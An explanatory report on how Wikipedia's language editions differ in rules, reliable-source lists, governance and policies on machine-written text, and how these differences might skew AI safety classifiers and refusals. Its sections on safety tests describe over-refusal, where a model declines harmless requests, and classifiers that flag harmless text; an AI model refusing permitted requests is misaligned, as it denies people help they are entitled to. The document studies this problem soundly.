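# How Wikipedia's rules differ between languages, and whether this biases AI safety classifiers and refusals

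## What are Wikipedia's language editions, and how could their rules affect AI safety tests?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. It began in English in January 2001, German and Catalan versions followed two months later, and by December 2026 there were 348 active language editions. Each edition is a separate encyclopedia rather than a translation of another, with its own articles, community of editors and, to a large extent, rules on which publications to trust, which people and events deserve an article, and whether a machine may write the text.

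Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on text from Wikipedia's language editions. They also train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and they build filters to catch harmful messages. Both safeguards work better in some languages than in others, and the editions' rules could be one cause. Any effect would be indirect, because several steps separate a decision by volunteer editors from a score on a safety test.

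### How an edition works

Most editions let anyone change an article, even without an account (Johnson and Lescak, 2022, *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*). The software keeps every earlier version, so an editor who objects to a change can restore the old text, which is called a revert. When two editors keep reverting each other, they should discuss the change on the article's talk page. The English edition's page on consensus describes the aim of these discussions as a compromise that meets editors' legitimate concerns, which requires neither unanimity nor a vote.

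Every edition has some test of notability, meaning whether a subject may have its own article. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can delete an article if its subject fails this test. They can also block disruptive editors and lock articles against changes. On the English edition, they must never use these powers to get their way in a dispute, according to Wikipedia's page on administrators.

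*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) studied administrators across 284 editions. A candidate for administrator usually stands on a public page, where other editors ask questions and say whether they are for or against, and typically needs about two-thirds support. Some editions grant the role indefinitely and others for a fixed term, and removing a bad administrator may take a formal vote or a committee's decision, depending on the edition. In a small edition, a handful of people can decide what the rules mean in practice. Only 21 of the 284 editions had 20 or more administrators active in a month in 2024. The English edition has about 250,000 active users, while the Māori edition has 17. The Greenlandic edition had one editor, who asked for its closure in 2025 after error-ridden AI text had flooded it, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) by the German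 broadcaster DW.

The editions share three core content policies. Verifiability means readers can check an article's claims against a published source. No original research means editors may not add facts or conclusions of their own. Neutral point of view (NPOV) means an article fairly summarises the significant views in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence there.

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires editors to keep their own opinions out of the wording, but does not require them to give each side equal space. An article about the Earth should not give flat-earth belief any prominence, and if the reliable sources on a politician are mostly damning, a neutral summary of them will be too. Sources don't have to be neutral either. A government website may present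 only the official view and still be highly reliable on what the government's position is. Even under shared policies, then, an article's content depends heavily on which sources an edition's editors accept as reliable, and Johnson and Lescak report that this can vary greatly between editions. Communities also interpret and enforce NPOV for themselves, and only 126 editions had a page for the policy when Johnson and colleagues counted.

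No central editor removes these differences. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, leaves content policy to the communities and, according to Johnson and colleagues, takes direct action only in rare cases that involve the law or someone's safety. Four of that paper's five authors work for the Foundation, so this is partly a self-description. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, is more critical. It argues that the Foundation can quietly influence which research on Wikipedia is done, because it controls funding and access to internal data, and that its guidelines for researchers treat Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one.

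The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported in April that the Foundation also planned a working group to recommend common standards on neutrality. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents such a standard for discussion. The standard is a few short paragraphs long, and under it local consensus cannot override neutrality. Its main purpose is to help small editions that have no time to write their own policy. An editor with the username ToBeFree replied under the article that consensus often ends up as a vote, that such votes end differently in different editions, and that a global policy would not fix this.

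Wikipedia has separate editions for different languages, not different countries. The English, French and Arabic editions have editors from many countries, while the Croatian and Japanese editions each depend much more on editors from a single country. A language can also have more than one edition. Serbo-Croatian has four, one under that name and one each for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Johnson and Lescak cite evidence that a diverse community of editors helps keep articles neutral, especially on history and politics.

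### What a language model learns, and what a safety test measures

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, developers train it on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, much of which comes from the web. The model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more likely. Nothing in this process marks which sentences are true. The model learns grammar, facts and whatever associations the corpus contains. If a group's name mostly appears near the word "terrorist", the model learns to predict the two together.

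Next, in post-training, developers use a much smaller collection of example answers and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and to decline requests that could do harm, which is called refusing. For example, developers intend the model to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. If it also refuses a harmless request, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program, it is over-refusing.

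Many services add a safety classifier, also called a guard model, used only to label text as harmful or safe. It may check the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both. Developers often start from a pretrained language model and train it further on labelled examples, so a classifier can pick up bias from either the original model or the examples. A typical classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags everything above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, so a classifier that flags 80 out of 1,000 harmless questions has a rate of 8%. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but the classifier then misses more harmful texts.

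*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured how often five openly available systems flagged harmless text and missed harmful text. One toxicity classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences in the test and missed 42% of the hateful ones that contained no slurs or open insults. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, and many quote or reject a hateful remark, so the rate of false alarms is probably lower in ordinary conversation. The paper argues that existing systems react more to a message's wording than to what the message does. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems. One known problem is that a classifier can come to treat a group's name alone as a sign of abuse if abusive training examples mention the group often enough.

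### From rules to safety tests

A Wikipedia edition's rules shape its articles, which enter the data used to train AI models. The data shape a model's behaviour, which safety tests measure with figures such as a false positive rate or a refusal rate. The rules could therefore affect test results, but each step needs its own evidence.

*Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) compares the research that the editions cite and counts 2.3 million publications that appear in other editions but not in the English one. The editions' contents therefore differ, but a count of citations cannot separate the effects of an edition's rules or their enforcement from other causes, because editors who work in different languages also have different libraries available and different interests. Taylor also warns that AI developers who rely on English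 alone risk an anglocentric bias. That is a reasonable inference from the citations, though the study has no data on how any model behaves.

Wikipedia could affect AI safety tests in three ways, most directly as training text. In 2022, Johnson and Lescak judged that many, and perhaps all, large language models had used it extensively. It made up more than half of the training data for BERT, an influential model from 2018. Nearly all the Wikipedia datasets for training language models included every article, regardless of quality.

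Wikipedia's rules can also affect classifiers through labels. A classifier learns from examples that people have sorted into good and bad, and Wikipedia's volunteers do this when they revert unwelcome edits or decide which newspapers are trustworthy. Developers can turn these decisions into labels, or they can collect comments from talk pages and pay people to grade them for abuse. They can also treat Wikipedia as a model of good writing and build a quality filter, a program that selects web pages for a pretraining corpus by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. Each community's habits then affect the data. For example, Johnson and Lescak note that some communities coordinate their work on Facebook or Telegram instead of on talk pages, which changes the conversations that researchers can extract.

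Test material can also come from Wikipedia. SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test, uses its articles, and a safety test could take questions or reference answers from them too. If a reference answer follows one edition's account of an event, a model that gives another edition's account loses marks, regardless of its training data. Test makers have often picked well-written or much-linked articles, while training sets include nearly everything, so a slanted article in a neglected part of an edition is more likely to end up in training data than in a test.

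### One protest, followed through the chain

Suppose that dockworkers in a fictional country with a tightly controlled press occupy a harbour to demand higher pay. The country's largest newspaper, which the state owns, calls them extremists. The Wikipedia edition in the national language treats the newspaper as a reliable source, and its article on the protest also calls them extremists. The article goes into a pretraining corpus, where a model learns to associate the protest with extremism, and a developer builds a safety classifier from that model. When somebody asks a chatbot in the national language what day the protest began, the classifier flags the question. On a test that contains such questions, the false positive rate would be higher for this language than for others. The same association could also lead the chatbot to decline to answer, which would count as over-refusal.

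The effect could disappear at any step. Editors who accept the newspaper as a source do not have to state its view as fact. They can write that the government calls the dockworkers extremists, since the government's position is the one thing the newspaper is surely reliable on, and include foreign reporting alongside it. An edition with editors in several countries is more likely to use that wording than one whose editors all read the same press.

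Even if the article states the charge as fact, it is one page in a vast training corpus, and a filter may remove it. The corpus will probably include other accounts of the protest, some in other languages. It may also include the newspaper's own website, in which case the model could learn the association even if Wikipedia had never covered the protest. A researcher who finds the association in a model therefore cannot assume that the edition's rule on sources caused it.

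Later training can also weaken the association. The classifier learns what to flag directly from labelled examples. For recent multilingual guard models, many of these are machine-translated from English safety data, which is unlikely to mention a local harbour. Any association that remains may be too weak to change the classifier's decisions. Suppose the question about the date would have scored 0.15 and the association raises it to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still doesn't flag it, and the false positive rate doesn't change. If the question had started at 0.45, the same increase would have caused the classifier to flag it.

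The test also has to include questions about the subject. Imagine 1,000 harmless questions in the national language, five of them about the protest. If the classifier wrongly flags all five and would otherwise have passed them, the false positive rate rises by half a percentage point. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, where the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 800 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting that one language fares five points worse, which is ten times the difference in this example. A general safety test would almost certainly miss the errors about the harbour, though a test made up of questions about contested local events might detect them.

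## How far do the rules differ from one edition to another?

The five largest Wikipedias share about 44 rules, including neutrality, and each has many more that some or all of the others lack. This estimate is based on data from *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias* (Hwang and Shaw, 2022), which identified 780 rule pages in the English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish editions and traced every change to them from the start of each edition to December 2020. Many smaller editions have never written even their own neutrality policy.

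### Counting the rules

No edition keeps its rules in a single code. The English edition distinguishes policies from guidelines, the German edition has *Richtlinien* and the French edition has *recommandations*, and these categories do not match. Hwang and Shaw therefore used their own definition, counting a page as a rule if it told editors how to do things, the community would treat it as an official expectation for all contributions, and breaking it could have consequences. They excluded proposals, essays and technical instructions. To find candidates, they searched each edition's lists, categories, navigation boxes and shortcuts (abbreviations such as "WP:NPOV" that editors cite in arguments). They relied on Google Translate for languages they did not know, so they may have misjudged some borderline pages.

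Hwang and Shaw matched rules across editions using interlanguage links, which join pages on the same subject in different editions. Most of these links depend on Wikidata, a central database that gives each subject an identifier. If the English and Japanese neutrality pages carry the same identifier, the software links them. Hwang and Shaw found 221 rule pages with links to all four of the other editions in the study, 300 with links to one, two or three, and 259 with none.

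The 221 fully linked pages are 28% of the total. They represent a core of about 44 rules, because each rule is counted once in each of the five editions. The core makes up a smaller share of the rulebook in editions whose communities have written more rules beyond it.

| Edition | Rule pages | Shared core as a share of them | People who edited the rules or their talk pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 313 | 14% | 80,478 |
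| French | 127 | 35% | 6,424 |
| German | 122 | 36% | 13,601 |
| Japanese | 113 | 39% | 5,523 |
| Spanish | 105 | 42% | 7,130 |

Counting each rule once, no matter how many editions have it, makes the overlap look even smaller. The 300 partly linked pages represent between 75 rules (if each exists in four editions) and 150 (if each exists in two). By this count, the five editions together have roughly 380 to 450 different rules. All five share 10 to 12% of these, and well over half exist in only one edition.

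The English rulebook is about three times as long as the Spanish one, which largely explains the low English figure in the table. A long rulebook can mean that a community regulates more or that editors have spread the same advice over more pages.

Two editions may have the same rule even if no interlanguage link connects their pages. Suppose one edition has a single page on deleting articles and another has four, for requests, votes, urgent cases and appeals. An interlanguage link can join the single page to only one of the four, so the other three look unique even if both communities follow the same procedure. A link can also be missing because one edition puts the rule in a section of a longer page, or because volunteers have not created the link yet.

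Hwang and Shaw acknowledge that the links are imperfect and that some join pages with quite different content. The 28% may therefore understate how many subjects the rulebooks share and overstate how similar their instructions to editors are.

### How the rulebooks grew apart

Depending on the edition, roughly 50 to 80% of the rules date from its first five years, according to *Replication data release for examining how rules and rule-making across Wikipedias evolve* by the Community Data Science Collective, Hwang and Shaw's research group. The Collective later corrected a data-processing error and says the error did not affect the results.

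Japanese editors created 29 rules in their first year of rule-making, about a quarter of the eventual total, and at least 16 of these began as translations from English. The English edition had started writing rules two years earlier, so Japanese editors could borrow a neutrality policy, a style manual and deletion procedures.

Editors then added local rules. In all five editions, the share of rules found in only one or two editions rose over time, although the rulebooks diverged more slowly after about the fifth year. By the time of the study, such rules made up about a fifth or more of every rulebook. Rules that exist in only one edition are typically shorter and newer than the core rules, with a median creation year of 2007, compared with 2004 for the core.

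Rules that only one edition has are also much less prominent. A typical one has links from 449 other pages, compared with 31,806 for a typical core rule. Automatic notices, such as the welcome message on a new user's page, probably inflate the core figure, since they often link to the basic policies. But editors also devote most of their rule-related work, and a growing share of it, to widely shared rules, so these rules seem to matter more in practice.

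Much of this work is arguing about rules rather than changing their text. In four of the editions, 60 to 90% of recent rule-related edits were on talk pages, compared with about 40% in the Spanish edition. Hwang and Shaw take the busy talk pages as a sign that each community keeps interpreting and adapting the shared rules for itself. They counted edits and links but didn't compare the pages' content in detail, so it is unclear from their data whether these discussions make the editions more or less alike. It is also unclear why the rulebooks diverged or how this affected articles.

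The pattern may not hold for smaller editions. Hwang and Shaw point out that a small, recent edition may copy its rules from an older one. If so, the written rules of those two editions would be more alike than those of the English and German editions.

### Few people decide what counts as a rule

Anyone can write a page of advice for other editors. A box at the top shows whether the page is a policy, a guideline or something with less authority. Editors add the box with a template, a short piece of code. In *Templates and sovereignty*, Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2026) examined how 15 important rules became official over 15 years. They focused on the English and Spanish editions, with comparisons from the Arabic, Dutch and French ones, and read the edits and editors' comments to find out how people had established that the community agreed.

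All five editions present their policies as an expression of consensus. Jankowski and colleagues found votes, polls and discussions, but none large enough to show what the whole community wanted. Instead, very few editors judged that a consensus existed and labelled the page accordingly. Jankowski and colleagues conclude that these editors determined the consensus rather than reflecting it. Many of the English edition's core policies were in place by the end of 2005, when it had about 600,000 registered users. Eighteen years later it had 46.5 million, nearly all of whom had joined since.

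If thousands of people follow a policy without complaint, they may well support it, even if only a handful approved it. But their silence is weak evidence of support if the policy is very hard to change. The July 2026 issue of The Signpost, which opens with *An exclusive club* by Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026), includes an essay on this problem by Lodewijk, a Dutch editor who researches online decision-making. In Lodewijk's experience, large communities can often add a rule for a new problem but rarely rewrite an old one. A policy discussion counts as well attended with 150 participants on the English edition and with 50 on the Dutch edition.

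Recent decisions on the English Wikipedia drew even fewer people. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that 89 editors took part in a decision to add a feature to the main page and 74 in one about the privileges of new accounts, a tiny fraction of the edition's active users.

Lodewijk does not know how far the Dutch experience applies elsewhere, but it fits Hwang and Shaw's data, in which the early rules persist and local additions accumulate. A community that settled on an unusual reading of a rule in 2005 may still have that reading, whether or not today's editors would choose it.

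In small editions, discussions often end because nobody replies, and a single opponent can be a sizeable part of the community. According to Lodewijk, a group small enough to meet in one room can simply agree on a new direction. Some communities instead borrow policies from other editions, as the Bangla edition did with its neutrality policy.

### Neutrality as a test case

In 2025, Johnson and colleagues found a neutrality policy page in 126 Wikipedia editions, only a little over a third of today's total, even though neutrality is one of Wikipedia's founding principles. They looked for titles comparable to that of the English page, so their count, like a count of links, may miss editions that have the rule under another name or as part of a general guide to writing articles.

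Risker, who took part in the working group on neutrality, says the group found that editors of younger and smaller editions accepted the principle, but many had not written it down or had only linked to another edition's policy, often the English one. The English policy had become long and complex. It suited a mature edition with many specialised procedures, but was of little use to a few people trying to write their first thousand articles.

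The Wikimedia Foundation announced this working group in March 2025. JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB (2025), in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies*, described the plan as the Foundation's first attempt to lead a review of a core content policy across all languages. JPxG asked whether the standards would be compulsory. A Foundation employee replied that an analysis of existing policies would come first, and did not say either way. In the comments, one editor objected that the independence of each edition protects Wikipedia against manipulation, and that a central authority would be easier to capture. However, a few administrators can take over a small independent edition, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia.

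After a board meeting in August 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) announced that it had published the analysis. It also promised a proposal for common standards and a method for studying how neutrality principles work on contentious topics.

The proposed standard appeared in June 2026. An edition could meet it by writing a policy, including neutrality in its editing guidelines or linking to the common text, which is short enough for a small edition to translate in an evening. Risker expects no change on the English edition and most other mature ones, whose policies already cover everything in the proposal. Editors began discussing the proposal on 17 June and were due to finish on 15 July. The outcome is unclear.

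Under the proposed standard, articles should reflect the range of knowledge in reliable sources. The standard has no test of whether a source is reliable, and it doesn't mention giving each view its due proportion, which Johnson and colleagues consider just as important as an impartial tone and often much harder to assess. In the earlier example of the harbour protest, the edition could adopt the standard word for word, keep trusting the state newspaper, and still call the dockworkers extremists.

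The editor ToBeFree objected that communities will continue to settle such matters by local votes, and called the exemption ironic and mostly symbolic. The objection is strong because, although the standard places neutrality above consensus, editors still need some kind of consensus on what neutrality requires in a particular article. Even a single edition can apply the policy unevenly. Johnson and colleagues note that editors of the English edition demand better sources for medical claims than for most others, and sometimes leave judgments on a topic to a group that specialises in it.

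An experiment with language models gives some idea of how much Wikipedia's written neutrality policy leaves unsaid. *Seeing Like an AI*, which Bri and colleagues reviewed in the same July issue, tested whether models could apply the policy. Given equal numbers of biased and unbiased edits, the models identified 64% correctly, where guessing would average 50%. Some models saw too much bias and others too little. When rewriting biased passages, the models removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not. Paid raters still tended to find the models' versions more neutral than the editors'.

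The experiment used old models, including GPT-4 and the 2022 version of ChatGPT, so newer ones may do better. Some of the errors may reflect the models' limitations rather than gaps in the policy. But the raters' preference suggests that experienced editors have developed an idea of neutrality that differs from the public's and that a newcomer could not learn from the policy alone. Editors of another edition, working from a translation of the same policy, could have developed a different idea of it.

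### Who may write, and with what tools

Editions also differ in whom they allow to write. On the English edition, publishing a new article directly requires an account at least four days old with ten edits. For some of the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict, an editor needs 30 days and 500 edits. According to Czarking0 and colleagues, the 74 editors who discussed these thresholds in 2026 agreed only that the waiting period should start with a user's first edit instead of the creation of the account. The editor who summed up the discussion noted a general lack of evidence for any change.

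Since 2020, the Portuguese edition has required an account to edit articles. The German edition lets people edit without one, but holds back newcomers' changes until an experienced editor has checked them, so most readers see only the approved version. The English edition uses this kind of review on selected pages.

These restrictions mainly stop vandalism and careless edits. Rules on software can affect an edition's text more, because a program can produce articles much faster than volunteers can read them.

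Wikipedia's translation tool shows an existing article next to an empty page and, for many languages, offers a machine translation for the editor to correct. By May 2025, editors had created more than two million articles with the tool, according to a Foundation post that Johnson and colleagues cite. The English edition restricts the tool to editors with at least 500 edits and has switched off the machine translation, while many small editions let newcomers use both the tool and its machine translation. So the rules are often loosest in the editions with the fewest people to correct a bad translation, though these editions also need new articles the most.

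Abstract Wikipedia, which the Foundation's board approved in 2020, is meant to produce articles in many languages without a translator. Volunteers describe a subject in a language-independent form, and software turns the description into sentences in each language. The aim is to give small editions articles that they have too few editors to write. Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026) reported in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* that editors debated in summer 2026 whether to pause the project's expansion or close it. Critics did not want small editions to receive its articles in their current state. The Foundation replied that it was confident in its approach and expected the quality to improve.

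The English edition has tightened its rules on AI-written text. In August 2026, Czarking0 and colleagues reported that editors had extended speedy deletion, which lets an administrator remove a page without the usual discussion, to all "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" (those written by a large language model). Speedy deletion does not cover a page that only seems likely to be AI-written. Editors also expanded the list of technical signs that identify LLM-generated pages, but left it somewhat unclear how to treat computer code.

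The decision applies only to the English edition. Another community could translate the rule quickly, but enforcing it takes people who know the language well enough to recognise machine text and have time to look for it.

### When hardly anyone checks the text

The Swedish and Cebuano editions made different choices about a program called Lsjbot. Cebuano is a language of the southern Philippines with about 20 million speakers. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish academic, wrote Lsjbot to turn database entries on species and places into short articles, and it produced up to about 10,000 a day. By mid-2014 it had written about 2.7 million, mostly in Cebuano and Swedish.

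Swedish editors later turned against mass-produced articles, partly because the databases of places contained many errors, and deleted many of the articles. Their edition shrank from a peak of about 3.8 million articles to about 2.6 million. The Cebuano edition kept most of its mass-produced articles. It has about six million articles, more than any edition except the English one, but Lsjbot wrote most of them, so the total is a poor measure of how much Cebuano text people have written there.

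The Swedish and Cebuano editions used the same program and databases, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of a community's decision. But the Swedish edition has far more active editors, so the difference may partly reflect the number of volunteers. Cebuano editors who wanted to remove millions of pages would have had much more trouble finding people to inspect them.

In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots edition. The teenager had started at age 12, replacing words in English sentences with Scots words from an online dictionary, and had become one of the edition's administrators. About 1.5 million people told Scotland's 2011 census that they could speak Scots, but very few of them edited Wikipedia. Enforcing the core content policies would not have caught the problem,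 because an article can be neutral, verifiable and free of original research even if its language is wrong.

Greenlandic has only about 57,000 speakers. When the Greenlandic Wikipedia's one regular editor took charge, he found about 1,500 articles, nearly all written by people who did not speak the language, many of whom had used machine translation. He deleted most of the articles, but more machine-produced text arrived, so he asked for the edition to be closed. A ban on such text would have made little difference, because there was nobody else to enforce it.

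## Which sources does each edition accept?

In May 2023, only 12 Wikipedia editions had a perennial sources list, a page where editors record their view of often-disputed sources. The English list covered 1,156 web domains and the Russian list 60, and only nine domains were on both. In editions without a list, editors have to judge each source as it comes up, and some sources may go unchecked. Some developers train quality filters on the pages that Wikipedia cites, so editors' choices can affect those filters too.

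### How editors judge a source

English Wikipedia's verifiability policy doesn't allow editors to add something they know is true until a reliable source has published it. Quotations need a citation in the text, and so does any claim that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Most editions have their own version of the English guideline on reliable sources, according to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation.

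Editors on English Wikipedia look for sources with a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors, which usually requires an editorial team. They also consider the claim each source is meant to support. A local newspaper may be enough for the opening date of a bridge, but claims about living people need much stronger sources.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish biased sources, which represent a particular viewpoint, from unreliable ones, which misrepresent facts. Editors of the English Wikipedia accept Amnesty International's facts, for example, but may use more neutral wording than Amnesty does or attribute its opinions to it. They accept Arab News on most subjects, but consider it biased on Saudi politics because of its ties to the Saudi government. The distinction is harder to apply to a newspaper that leaves out whatever its owner dislikes, because such a paper can mislead readers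 without printing anything false.

### The five labels

When editors of the English Wikipedia keep arguing about the same source, they can record the outcome in a list called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The list dates from 2018 and has five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors trust the source on most matters within its expertise | Agence France-Presse |
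| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the circumstances | Anadolu Agency, on general topics |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid the source, and never use it for claims about a living person | AlterNet |
| Deprecated | A formal discussion has ruled out nearly all uses | Daily Mail |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks edits that add a link to the site, unless editors have approved an exception | City-Data |

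To deprecate a source, editors hold a request for comment, a formal discussion open to the whole community. Afterwards, the software usually warns anyone who tries to cite the source, and a program removes links that new or unregistered users add. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors may still cite a deprecated source in some cases, such as citing a newspaper for its own opinions. Blacklisting is technically stricter, but editors mostly use it against spam, so a blacklisted site may be no less accurate than a deprecated one.

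A label can apply to only one period or topic. English editors accept articles that the technology site CNET published before October 2020, but not those from November 2022 onwards, when it began publishing AI-generated articles full of errors. In June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, they rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, though they still accept it on American hate groups. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision.

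The labels seem to change what editors do. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) measured how long citations of deprecated and blacklisted sources survived in the English edition. The median citation lasted 146 days before removal in the year before editors classified the source, and 45 days in the year after. The share of articles that cited such sources also fell, from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% in 2022. Over the same period, the share that cited any of 791 dubious news sites from a list made outside Wikipedia stayed at 0.65%, so a general clean-up probably does not explain the fall. The survival figures leave out the Daily Mail and The Sun, whose status editors had debated several times.

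### Four lists compared

In *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) searched for links to domains on the English list to find out whether other editions avoid the same sources. They found 5.19 million articles, in 314 editions, that cited at least one of these domains. They also compared four of the 12 lists. Of the other eight, editors were not maintaining six, the French list had no explicit labels, and the Persian list covered only 14 sources.

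| Edition | Domains on its list | Also on the English list | Articles citing a domain on its own list | Articles citing a domain on the English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,156 | – | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 211 | 37 (17.5%) | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| Russian | 60 | 9 (15.0%) | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| Swedish | 51 | 28 (54.9%) | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The Swedish list has the highest percentage of domains in common with the English list, but that is only 28 domains. The Chinese list has 37 in common, about 3% of the English list. These figures don't measure agreement, because two communities can list the same domain but label it differently.

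The English total is also somewhat inflated. In a copy from March 2023, about half of the domains were blacklisted, according to *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026). A single decision can cover dozens of domains. The entry for Advameg, a company whose websites reuse other publishers' text, covers about 45.

The local lists also included domains that the English list lacked, 174 on the Chinese list and 51 on the Russian one. English editors are not always the strictest, since Russian editors had rejected news.rambler.ru and Chinese editors had rejected xuite.com, and neither site was on the English list.

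These counts are from 2023, and the lists keep changing. In 2025, English Wikipedia editors deprecated the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and Geni.com, a family-tree site that anyone can edit. They have since deprecated Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Lenta.ru, huanqiu.com and the Daily Mail

Baigutanova and colleagues grouped deprecated and blacklisted sources together as "non-authoritative". Among the 40 largest editions, the Russian, Armenian, Chinese, French and Bulgarian ones cited these sources in an unusually large share of articles. A few websites account for much of this pattern.

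The main source from the English blacklist in the Russian and Armenian editions was lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper. In March 2014, shortly after Russia's media regulator warned the site for interviewing a Ukrainian ultranationalist, its owner dismissed the editor, Galina Timchenko, and a journalist widely regarded as pro-Kremlin took over. In *Lenta.ru website is latest independent news outlet to be reined in*, Reporters Without Borders (2014) described the site up to then as one of Russia's few sources of independent news. In *The End of Free Press in Russia*, Lipman (2014) placed the dismissal within a wider crackdown on Russian media during the Ukrainian crisis. Baigutanova and colleagues counted domains, not publication dates, so their count doesn't separate articles published under Timchenko from later ones.

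The most prominent sources that the Chinese edition rejected were huanqiu.com and The Epoch Times. Huanqiu.com is the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, a daily tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, according to Wikipedia's article on the tabloid. English editors deprecated the Global Times almost unanimously in 2020 for publishing false or fabricated information, including propaganda and conspiracy theories. Its website may carry official announcements, but English editors prefer to cite copies published elsewhere.

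Most editors of the English edition regard The Epoch Times as an advocacy outlet for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and they deprecated it in 2019. The two sources therefore come from opposite sides of Chinese politics. Readers cannot tell from a high total of rejected sources whether an edition leans politically, or in which direction.

In the French edition, the main rejected source was City-Data, an Advameg site with statistics on American towns. English editors blacklisted Advameg's sites because they copy other publishers' material, sometimes without a proper licence. A French article that cites City-Data for a town's population may need a better source, but citing it is hardly a sign of political bias.

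Of the rejected sources, the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, is cited in the most editions, 181. The New York Times and the BBC are each cited in around 270. English editors made the Mail their first deprecated source in 2017 because of its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", and confirmed the decision two years later. Some had objected that the paper was reliable on certain subjects or had been more reliable in the past, and editors may still use old printed articles in a historical context. The decision applies only to the English edition. Most of the other 180 editions have no list where editors could record their own decision, so the citations are weak evidence that those editors trust the paper.

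### How rejected sources reach other editions

A source that English editors have rejected can remain in other language versions of the same article. To measure this, Baigutanova and colleagues counted the subjects on which both the English edition and another edition cite a given source, then divided by the number on which at least one of them does. If ten English articles and eight Bulgarian ones cite a website, and six subjects appear in both groups, the score is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5.

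On average, deprecated and blacklisted sources scored highest, and generally reliable sources scored lowest. Baigutanova and colleagues conclude that risks in a large edition can spread to smaller ones.

The score may exaggerate this difference. English articles cite newspapers such as The New York Times so often that a small edition could match only a fraction of those citations, which keeps the score low. English editors have removed many citations of rejected sources, so few remain and they are easier to match. The study also used a single snapshot of each article, which doesn't show where a citation first appeared. Some lenta.ru citations in English articles may have come from the Russian edition.

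Translation is one plausible way for rejected sources to spread between editions. An editor who translates an article usually copies its references too, and if an English editor later removes a bad one, the translation doesn't change. Of the Uzbek articles that cited a rejected source, 73% had begun as translations. The share was 58% in the Hebrew edition and under 5% in the Russian, Chinese, German, Italian and Japanese editions. Smaller communities often have the loosest rules on the translation tool, and they have fewer people to check the references it brings in.

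The Uzbek figure would be more informative alongside the share of all Uzbek articles that began as translations, which Baigutanova and colleagues do not report. If that share were also about 70%, translated articles would be no more likely than others to cite a rejected source, and most of the bad references would have come through translation only because most articles did.

### Predicting reliability from editors' behaviour

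Editors also show what they think of a source by keeping or removing it. If they did this similarly in every edition, a program could use their edits to suggest ratings for editions without a list. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the idea on about 84,000 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, and about 336,000 versions in other languages.

For each website, the researchers calculated 52 measures from the articles' edit histories, such as how many articles cited it, how long the citations lasted and who removed them. None of the measures depends on the language of the text. The researchers then trained a model to classify websites as reliable or unreliable, using the ratings in the English list as the correct answers. They counted deprecated, blacklisted and generally unreliable sites as unreliable and left out sites without consensus.

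D'Ignazi and colleagues graded the model with an F1 score, which penalizes both wrong labels and missed sites. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets about 0.5 when the two groups are equally large. On English articles about climate change, the model scored 0.81 and correctly identified 83% of the unreliable sites. A site was more likely to be reliable if its citations lasted a long time, and less likely if registered editors removed them.

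One of the model's errors was rating ResearchGate, where academics upload their papers, as reliable. The English list classes it as unreliable because it is a self-publishing platform, but editors keep links to it, perhaps because it has free copies of paywalled journal articles. The model's rating may match editors' practice better than the list does.

Performance was worse in smaller editions, with scores averaging about 0.65 in medium-sized ones and varying widely in the smallest. For small editions, a model trained only on English did worse than random guessing in over 70% of cases. A model trained on all languages, with each measure converted to a rank within its own edition, beat random guessing in more than 65% of them.

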